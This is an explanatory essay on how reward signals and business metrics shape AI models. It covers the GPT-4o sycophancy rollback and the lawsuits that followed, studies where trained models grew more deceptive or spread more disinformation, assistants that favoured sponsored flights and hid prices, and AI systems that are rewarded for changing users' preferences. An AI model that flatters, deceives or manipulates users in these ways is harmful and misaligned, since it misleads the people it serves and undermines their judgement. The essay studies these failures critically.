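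OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the model's shift towards them.

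A new signal can have this effect even if the primary reward is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 higher for a candid reply than for a flattering one, while the click reward is 0.5 higher for the flattering one. If clicks have a weight of 0.4, the combined reward is still 0.1 higher for the candid reply, but at a weight of 0.8 it is 0.1 higher for the flattering one. For a model that starts out writing both equally often, with β at 0.05, that change in weight raises the share of flattering replies under the best policy from 12% to 88%. OpenAI's account does not include the actual weights, so this example illustrates only how abrupt the change can be.

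OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, where a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, but none of its release checks tested for it.

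Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the numbers were favourable and users in the trial had liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. OpenAI said this change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

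The company promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy, hallucination and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

OpenAI had said in a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with draft A, because the customer finds out about the refund within days, but it would help less with a user who goes on enjoying the flattery.

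### What the New York Times reported about return rates

OpenAI's own posts describe a problem with reward signals and testing. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds a commercial motive. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. It reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success for the team behind the product.

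Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that HH did too much to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the performance figures outweighed this concern.

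In the newspaper's account, OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks in training and return rates to help choose between finished versions, so the account does not show that OpenAI trained the model to bring people back. OpenAI partly corroborates the account, since it lists usage patterns among the things it compares in A/B tests, but in explaining the April release it mentions only that users liked the model.

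OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company builds ChatGPT to help people reach their goals and looks at whether they return as a sign that it is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Return rates remained a concern after the rollback. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end.

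### Did the reward signal cause the flattery?

OpenAI knows more about its own training than outsiders do, and its explanation fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation a few months earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached a firmer conclusion. After examining what had gone into HH, they decided that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But a company may also find it easier to admit a technical mistake than a decision to favour return visits.

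The published evidence does not isolate the effect of the clicks, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It thought each might have contributed. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI never published a comparison between the April model and one trained identically but without the new signal, which would have been the most informative evidence.

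OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the previous version, to which the company had just returned. GG dates from March, so the signal added in April cannot explain its flattery. Other user feedback might, because OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a regular part of how it shapes its models.

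Users' approval also affected which version was chosen. Even if the new signal had made no difference in training, picking the candidate that users liked best would have favoured a flattering one. Approval therefore probably helped cause the April behaviour, through training, selection or both. How much the new reward signal contributed is unknown.

The update was also live for all users for only about four days. It cannot by itself explain the harms in later lawsuits, many of which involve months of conversation or other versions of ChatGPT.

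### Retirement and lawsuits

GPT-4o stayed popular with some users long after the rollback. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that these users had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred the model's warmth, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but if that figure covers all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among the subscribers who could still select it. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

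In December 2025, a group of US state attorneys general (2025) warned 13 AI companies in a letter that giving RLHF too much influence, for instance by rewarding thumbs-up clicks, can make a model more sycophantic. They asked the companies to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue. The letter relies on OpenAI's own account of GPT-4o, so it is not independent evidence about that model.

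Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General (2026) calls ChatGPT's sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that the company put users at risk to increase its market value. Eleven days later, OpenAI received a subpoena for documents from a coalition of state attorneys general. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the coalition at 42 attorneys general and lists user engagement, retention and sycophancy among the subjects of the investigation. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, refers only to several states. OpenAI told Condon that it took the concerns seriously, would respond constructively and already had protections for minors and people in distress.

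On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Arizona's attorney general alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and that ChatGPT is designed to draw people in and maximise the time they spend on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Idaho's attorney general alleges that misleading safety claims deepened people's trust in ChatGPT and so increased engagement and revenue, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who came to harm.

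OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and that its protections for younger users go further than those in many other AI products. These protections include parental controls and reminders to take breaks. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, the company also says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. All the incidents in the lawsuits may predate August 2026, according to the same report, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

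These remain allegations, and the cases may not answer the question about GPT-4o's reward. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the October suits as alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put vulnerable people at risk. A state might be able to prove that without showing which reward signal produced the behaviour. The documents OpenAI has to hand over could be more informative, particularly if they include tests of the April model with and without the clicks.

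## What happens when a business metric is the reward?

The company runs the support desk to make money, and it counts chats closed without a transfer because that number seems to correlate with profit. A business metric like this can miss what the company wants. Draft A closes the chat today, but a customer who never gets the refund may take their business elsewhere, and the count doesn't include that loss.

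What the company wants may also differ from what its customers or the public need. Suppose a third of the customers who are owed a refund give up if the instructions are confusing enough. Training on profit would then favour an assistant that is vague about the refund form, even if the company could measure its long-run profit perfectly.

### Rewarding only the measurable part of a job

Economists encountered both gaps long before anyone trained a chatbot. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that many employees get a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of their work well, because a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

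In their model, an employer (the principal) hires a worker (the agent) who divides effort among several tasks. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The best bonus maximises the value of the work minus the worker's cost of effort and the cost of exposing the worker to risk. When there are two tasks and the employer cannot measure the second at all, it is

b = (v₁ − s × v₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

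v₁ is the value of one more unit of the measured task, v₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and s is how much of the unmeasured task the worker drops for each extra unit of the measured one. In the denominator, r is the worker's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and k is how much the bonus must rise to obtain one more unit of measured work. The bonus should therefore be smaller when the measure is noisier. Training does not have to compensate an AI for risk, so r is 0 and the bonus depends only on the numerator.

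Suppose each extra chat a support worker handles is worth $1 to the company, and each careful check of the refund policy is worth $2.

| Checks dropped per extra chat (s) | Best bonus per chat |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 |
| 0.25 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | $0 |
| 0.75 | −$0.50 |

In the third row, the company can count chats perfectly and wants more of them, yet it should pay no bonus for them. If the cost of effort follows a simple quadratic formula, a bonus of $1 would bring 1.33 more chats and 0.67 fewer checks. The two effects cancel, and the company would still have to pay the worker $0.67 for the extra effort. If handling chats made checking easier, s would be negative and the best bonus would exceed $1.

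Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and the worker can shift effort freely between tasks, the best bonus is zero even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Any positive bonus would move all the effort to the measured task.

The fixed wage works in this model because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. A language model's starting policy is roughly similar, since it writes passable drafts before any reinforcement learning. Paying a fixed wage corresponds to leaving the metric out of training, and paying a small bonus corresponds to giving the metric a low weight or keeping a heavy KL penalty.

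It is less clear what corresponds to effort for an assistant. An assistant doesn't tire, so its tasks compete mainly when the same reply has to serve both, for example when telling the customer about the form leads them to ask for a human colleague.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong bonus for the measured tasks cannot distort work on the others.

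### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the relevant facts. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward designers face much the same obstacles, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

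One remedy from contract theory is to sell the firm to the agent. An owner bears the consequences of decisions that no contract covers, so the contract has less to specify. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned branches typically get no performance pay.

For an AI, selling the firm would mean rewarding it for the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system that tags photos for a social network could also be rewarded based on the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. They think this would have penalized Google's software for tagging Black people as gorillas, because the offence probably hurt the company on all of these measures. The support company could similarly reward its assistant for what each customer spends over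 the following year. That would narrow the first gap but not the second, since customers who give up on their refunds still add to profit.

The comparison with contracts fails because law and custom fill the gaps in a contract but not in a robot's reward. Suppose a firm pays someone for every box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows the firm could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box will knock the vase over if that is the quickest route. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that an AI must learn to predict what a community would condemn, and must treat condemnation as a penalty.

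Language models have since made the first half of this much easier, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people condemn. Most could explain why a false promise of a refund is wrong. But if the reward counts only closed chats, training raises the probability of whatever closes them, including replies the model would classify as dishonest if asked. A developer can also write the norm into the prompt, and one experiment tested how well that works.

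### Training on a simulated market

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, speeches for political candidates and social-media posts about news articles. The prompts instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

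For each item, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou used the choices to train models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trained it to predict what each person had thought of the two messages. El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the originals on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for faults.

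The abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes to 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement to 188.6% more disinformation. Only the engagement pair comes from a single training run. The run with the 6.3% sales gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the 14.0% rise comes from the same model trained with text feedback. The election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. This understates the harm, because disinformation rose by 26.2% in the Llama run.

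The simulated customers had to buy one of two products, so a 6.3% gain in sales means that they chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time.

| Training run | Choices won against the original model | Faulty messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
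| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

A fault means deceptive marketing in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. Most of the rates are low. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. The original model's rate varied by more than that across repeated checks with GPT-4o, from 1.76% to 2.54%. The increase for Qwen on social media is much more convincing, because the rate almost tripled and repeated checks gave very similar results.

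Two of the runs don't fit the idea of a bargain. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly won more customers. Llama's social-media posts won more approval, and the disinformation in them fell by more than a quarter.

The checks were also narrow. The disinformation check flagged a message only if it contained numbers or other quantities that were missing from the source. It caught a post saying that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. It would miss a false claim without a number, and would wrongly flag a correct figure that wasn't in the source.

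El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won about as many choices as before. Deceptive marketing and populist language again increased, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Training on an audience's choices can clearly make a model less honest even when it is told to be truthful, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the model, the task and the audience.

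El and Zou showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to paid participants to see whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treated the choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people judging the same few dozen pairs, so the result is less certain than the p-value of 0.00016 implies. The experiment also doesn't show that people liked the false claims, and no participant bought anything or learned whether a description was true.

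### What Twitter's ranking selected

Social networks have optimised for real users' behaviour for much longer. In early 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the algorithm's choices with what users said they wanted.

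The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents and left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18.

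Twitter's own randomised tests had already found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The algorithm therefore raised the business metric while barely improving how much people said they wanted the tweets they saw. For political tweets, the metric and people's stated preferences moved in opposite directions. This is better evidence about people than any simulated audience can give, but it comes from a single fortnight, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

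Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what participants said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. The amount of hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Even a metric that exactly matches what users want can conflict with what the public needs.

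### Tuning models to win votes

One metric AI companies compete on is their models' rank on the voting site Chatbot Arena, where a high rank brings publicity. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised the second-place score of an experimental version it had optimised for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd when the site added it a few days later. The site's operators said Meta had not made the difference clear enough and tightened their rules.

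Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. The operators disputed parts of the analysis, but such testing can inflate a rating by chance. Suppose the votes measure each variant's rating with a random error of 10 points. If a company enters 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best result, that result will be about 20 points too high on average. This is regressional failure, and it would occur even if voters' judgments were accurate on average.

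A developer can also target voters' tastes, such as the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in Arena data. In the Llama case, the company won votes with one model and gave developers a different one, so users did not even get the style that voters had liked.

### Advertising inside assistants

In 2024, Sam Altman said that advertising could make OpenAI's incentives diverge from those of its users, according to Forbes India's *OpenAI's ad turn*. But in January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements will not influence answers and will be clearly labelled and kept separate from them. OpenAI also says that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead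 of revenue.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February. Users who didn't want ads could pay for a higher plan or accept fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. In May, OpenAI announced plans to extend the test to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Google and Microsoft also show ads with their assistants' answers, while Anthropic has said that Claude will remain ad-free, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

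OpenAI's arrangement resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to divide the work. One system writes the answer and another earns the advertising money, so the company can optimise the advertising system hard without changing the answering system. The two stay separate only if advertising revenue plays no part in training the answering model or in choosing between its versions. The employees who told the New York Times about return rates said that metric was used to choose between versions.

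NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users cannot audit whether a company has tuned its answers to favour a product. They can, however, see where advertisements appear. Search Engine Land reports that in a study by the marketing company SE Ranking, every advertisement sat below the answer and about one in seven had nothing to do with the question. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's promise, but an advertisement's position can't show whether the answer above it has changed.

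To study who sees ChatGPT's advertisements, Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of seeing an advertisement fell by 2% for every $1,000 of household income associated with an account. If that rate held over a $50,000 difference in income, the higher-income account's odds would be a little over a third of the lower-income account's.

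A company could instead sell influence over the answer itself. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes finding the neurons that make a model more likely to recommend a particular brand and letting advertisers bid on how strongly to activate them. In the experiments, stronger activation reliably made the brand more prominent in the answer.

Users might not notice advertisements in a chatbot's replies. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 participants struggled to detect them. Inserting the advertisements lowered the model's scores by only about 2% on some standard tests, so those tests would be of little help in detecting them. Thumbs-up clicks would also be of little help if the people clicking can't tell that they are reading an advertisement.

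A system prompt can lead an assistant to favour a sponsor without any training towards that goal. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when the company's interest conflicts with the user's. In one scenario, the system prompt encouraged a travel assistant to favour sponsors, and the assistant could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another for $500 to $699. According to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, 18 of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. The abstract, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), reports that GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options in 94% of cases, and that Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in unfavourable comparisons in 24%.

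These models were following a hint in the prompt from the company deploying them, so the experiment is weak evidence of what training on advertising revenue would do. It also isn't evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers, since OpenAI says it gives the model no incentive to do so. The experiment does show that training a model to please users doesn't make it put their interests first when the prompt suggests otherwise.

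### The case for business metrics

Business metrics have advantages over ratings because they record what people do, often after those people have learned how things turned out. The customer who paid twice will know about the refund by the time they decide whether to buy again.

Return visits can carry the same kind of information. Agarwal and colleagues, whose work Milli and colleagues cite, built a recommendation system that uses the timing of people's returns to infer what they value on reflection rather than what they click on impulse. What a return means depends on the product. Someone who writes to a support desk again within a week probably still has a problem, but a person who opens a chatbot every day may find it useful or may have trouble stopping. A company can't tell which from the return rate alone. Even Twitter's engagement ranking did slightly better overall than showing the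 newest tweets, so engagement carried some information, though the signal was weak.

Advertising can also pay for something users want. OpenAI argues that it lets more people use better models without a subscription. The economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) partly supports this, since some users of plans funded fully by advertising are better off than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions. But users on ad-free plans and plans with fewer advertisements are worse off. In the model, the company also has a reason to hold back quality, because a better free plan reduces what others will pay to avoid advertisements. This conflict comes from what the company wants rather than from a failed metric.

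Defenders of markets can answer that competition punishes companies that mislead people. Suppose a false claim raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 56%, as in El and Zou's experiments. Each sale earns $10 at once and another $40 in later purchases, unless the buyer discovers the deception and leaves. If only the first sale counts, the false claim always earns more, an expected $5.60 against $5.00. If later purchases also count, honesty earns an expected $25 per customer, and the false claim earns more only if fewer than about 13% of buyers discover it. A longer horizon would therefore make many deceptions unprofitable. El and Zou's simulated customers never received the product, so they could not discover the deception and leave, but El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication.

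Some evidence suggests that advertising would make users trust an AI assistant less or leave it. In an Ipsos survey of 1,085 US adults, 63% agreed that advertisements would make them trust AI search results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. Digiday's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* quotes forum posts by ChatGPT users who said they would switch to a rival, but a few posts are weak evidence of what most people will do. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which labelling a recommendation as advertising reduced trust in the assistant. A company that wants to keep users' trust therefore has a reason to advertise less, but also to make the label harder to see.

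Competition works best against faults that customers discover and can trace to the company, such as the missing refund. But someone who books the $1,200 flight may never learn that the assistant could have offered one for $500.

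## What happens to the person inside the system?

Suppose the support desk scores each worker and the assistant together, by the share of replies that are correct. The assistant gets 90% of its drafts right, and one worker checks every draft and corrects half of the wrong ones, so their score is 95%. A year later, a new version gets 96% of drafts right and she has stopped checking, so their score is 96%. It would be 98% if she still checked. When the assistant is down, she now answers 70% of customers correctly, compared with 85% before.

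The score would also have reached 96% if the drafts had stayed as they were and she had learned to catch 60% of the errors. A company that looks only at the joint result can't tell whether she has learned the job or stopped doing it, and training on that result rewards both outcomes equally. To find out, the company would have to test her without the assistant.

The score also doesn't show whether the change serves her own aims. She may be glad never to read the refund policy again, or she may have hoped to become a supervisor. Her aims can also change, partly because of the assistant, and then it is unclear whether the assistant should serve her old aims or her new ones.

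### When the AI can change what a person wants

The theorems about hackable proxies compare a proxy with one fixed true reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where the true reward can change and the AI can help change it.

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible situations s, the possible actions a, the probability of each next situation s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state c for the person, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the AI's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_c(s, a, s′), and the rule for what happens next becomes

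T(s′, c′ | s, c, a)

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process models the probability of the next situation and the person's next cognitive state together, so a single action can change both. This makes "maximise total reward" an incomplete instruction, because the same person may score the same action differently in different cognitive states.

Their main example is a man called Bob and an AI that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now would score each exposure at −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his old self. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0. The table gives the total score for an AI that shows him conspiracy theories at every step.

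| Number of steps | Each step judged by Bob as he is at that step | Every step judged by the original Bob | Every step judged by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

The second column shows what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. With three or more steps, the AI gets a higher total reward by converting Bob than by leaving him alone, even though he would have objected beforehand. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

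Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a person who can change once and never change back. If the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the change yields more total real-time reward over a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss. A change that loses 10,000 points and then gains 1 point per step breaks even after 10,001 steps.

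A shorter horizon removes some of these incentives. An AI trained over two steps can't learn a way of influencing people that takes five, and it has less time to make up for any reward it loses at first. But a short horizon can hide harm that comes later. Clickbait raises the reward at the next step and makes users distrust later recommendations, so only a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

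This complicates the case for long-term business metrics. A longer horizon discourages a false sales claim because the buyer may discover it and leave, but it encourages converting Bob because he approves of the change afterwards and stays.

Standard RLHF for language models mostly scores one reply at a time, so its horizon is short. However, the rater scores the reply after reading it, and by then the reply may have changed their mind. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare RLHF to an objective they call final reward, in which the person judges everything by the preferences they hold at the end. In Bob's case, final reward favours conversion even with a single step, because Bob, once converted, gives conversion +100.

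### Whose preferences should count?

One alternative is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, so that changing them earns no direct reward. An AI trained on the original Bob's preferences would leave him alone. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later changed his mind by chance, the AI would try to change it back.

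Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot whose developer learns a reward model for a patient, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would then encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically retraining the reward model might not help, because a locked-in person may state the same preferences again.

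An assistant that maximizes initial reward can also push a person away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. The assistant urges him to write, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The assistant has done well according to his initial preferences, but he is now miserable and scores every further step at −10.

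Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Who judges the AI's behaviour | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Can make it worthwhile to change them |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock preferences in, or make the person miserable |
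| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop further, and can still push them off course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, looking only one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
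| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose, and the AI can still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective considers only policies that every version of the person would score at least as highly as inaction, a requirement Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. From these, the developer picks a policy for which no alternative would score higher with one version without scoring lower with another. An assistant that taught the support worker the refund policy might well pass, if she wanted to learn it beforehand and was glad afterwards that she had. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the original Bob objects to any exposure.

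These results rest on small invented examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume the AI knows how each version of the person would judge it. They argue that this assumption strengthens their case, because the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often any would fail in a real product. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without any general theory of whose preferences count.

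### Influence that people welcome

Preventing all influence would rule out much of what people want from AI. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can reverse our judgement. Suppose that Bob dreads exercise and would score his first session at −100, but that session makes him enjoy exercise, and he then scores each further session at +100. Most people would probably want an AI coach to get him through the first session. The mathematics is the same as in the conspiracy example, so we can't tell from the reward functions alone which influence is legitimate. Someone has to judge the content of the change and how the AI brought it about.

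Carroll had earlier worked with Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell on a method for detecting such changes, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). The method learns how recommendations affect users' preferences, then predicts a new recommender's effect on them before its release. To decide whether a shift is safe, they compare the resulting preferences with reference points, such as the user's initial preferences and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. They then train the recommender with a penalty for moving preferences away from these reference points.

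In simulation, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those trained without it. The predicted results correlated strongly with the true ones and gave the same ranking of recommenders.

The researchers could check this because they knew the simulated users' preferences. Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so the method has to infer them from clicks, using an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Developers could test whether the method predicts later clicks correctly, which would give some confidence in its estimates of their preferences. The choice of reference point also matters. A penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences would discourage a recommender from drawing someone into conspiracy theories, but also from introducing them to a kind of music they grow to love.

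### Flattery and people's judgement of their own conduct

Experiments on influence have mostly looked for smaller changes than Bob's. In March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 leading models affirmed what users had done or planned to do, then ran controlled experiments with 2,405 people to test how this flattery affected them.

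The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, and so a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase.

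In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that affirmed them or one that did not. The affirming model agreed with users about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

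The table gives the effect of the affirming reply in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
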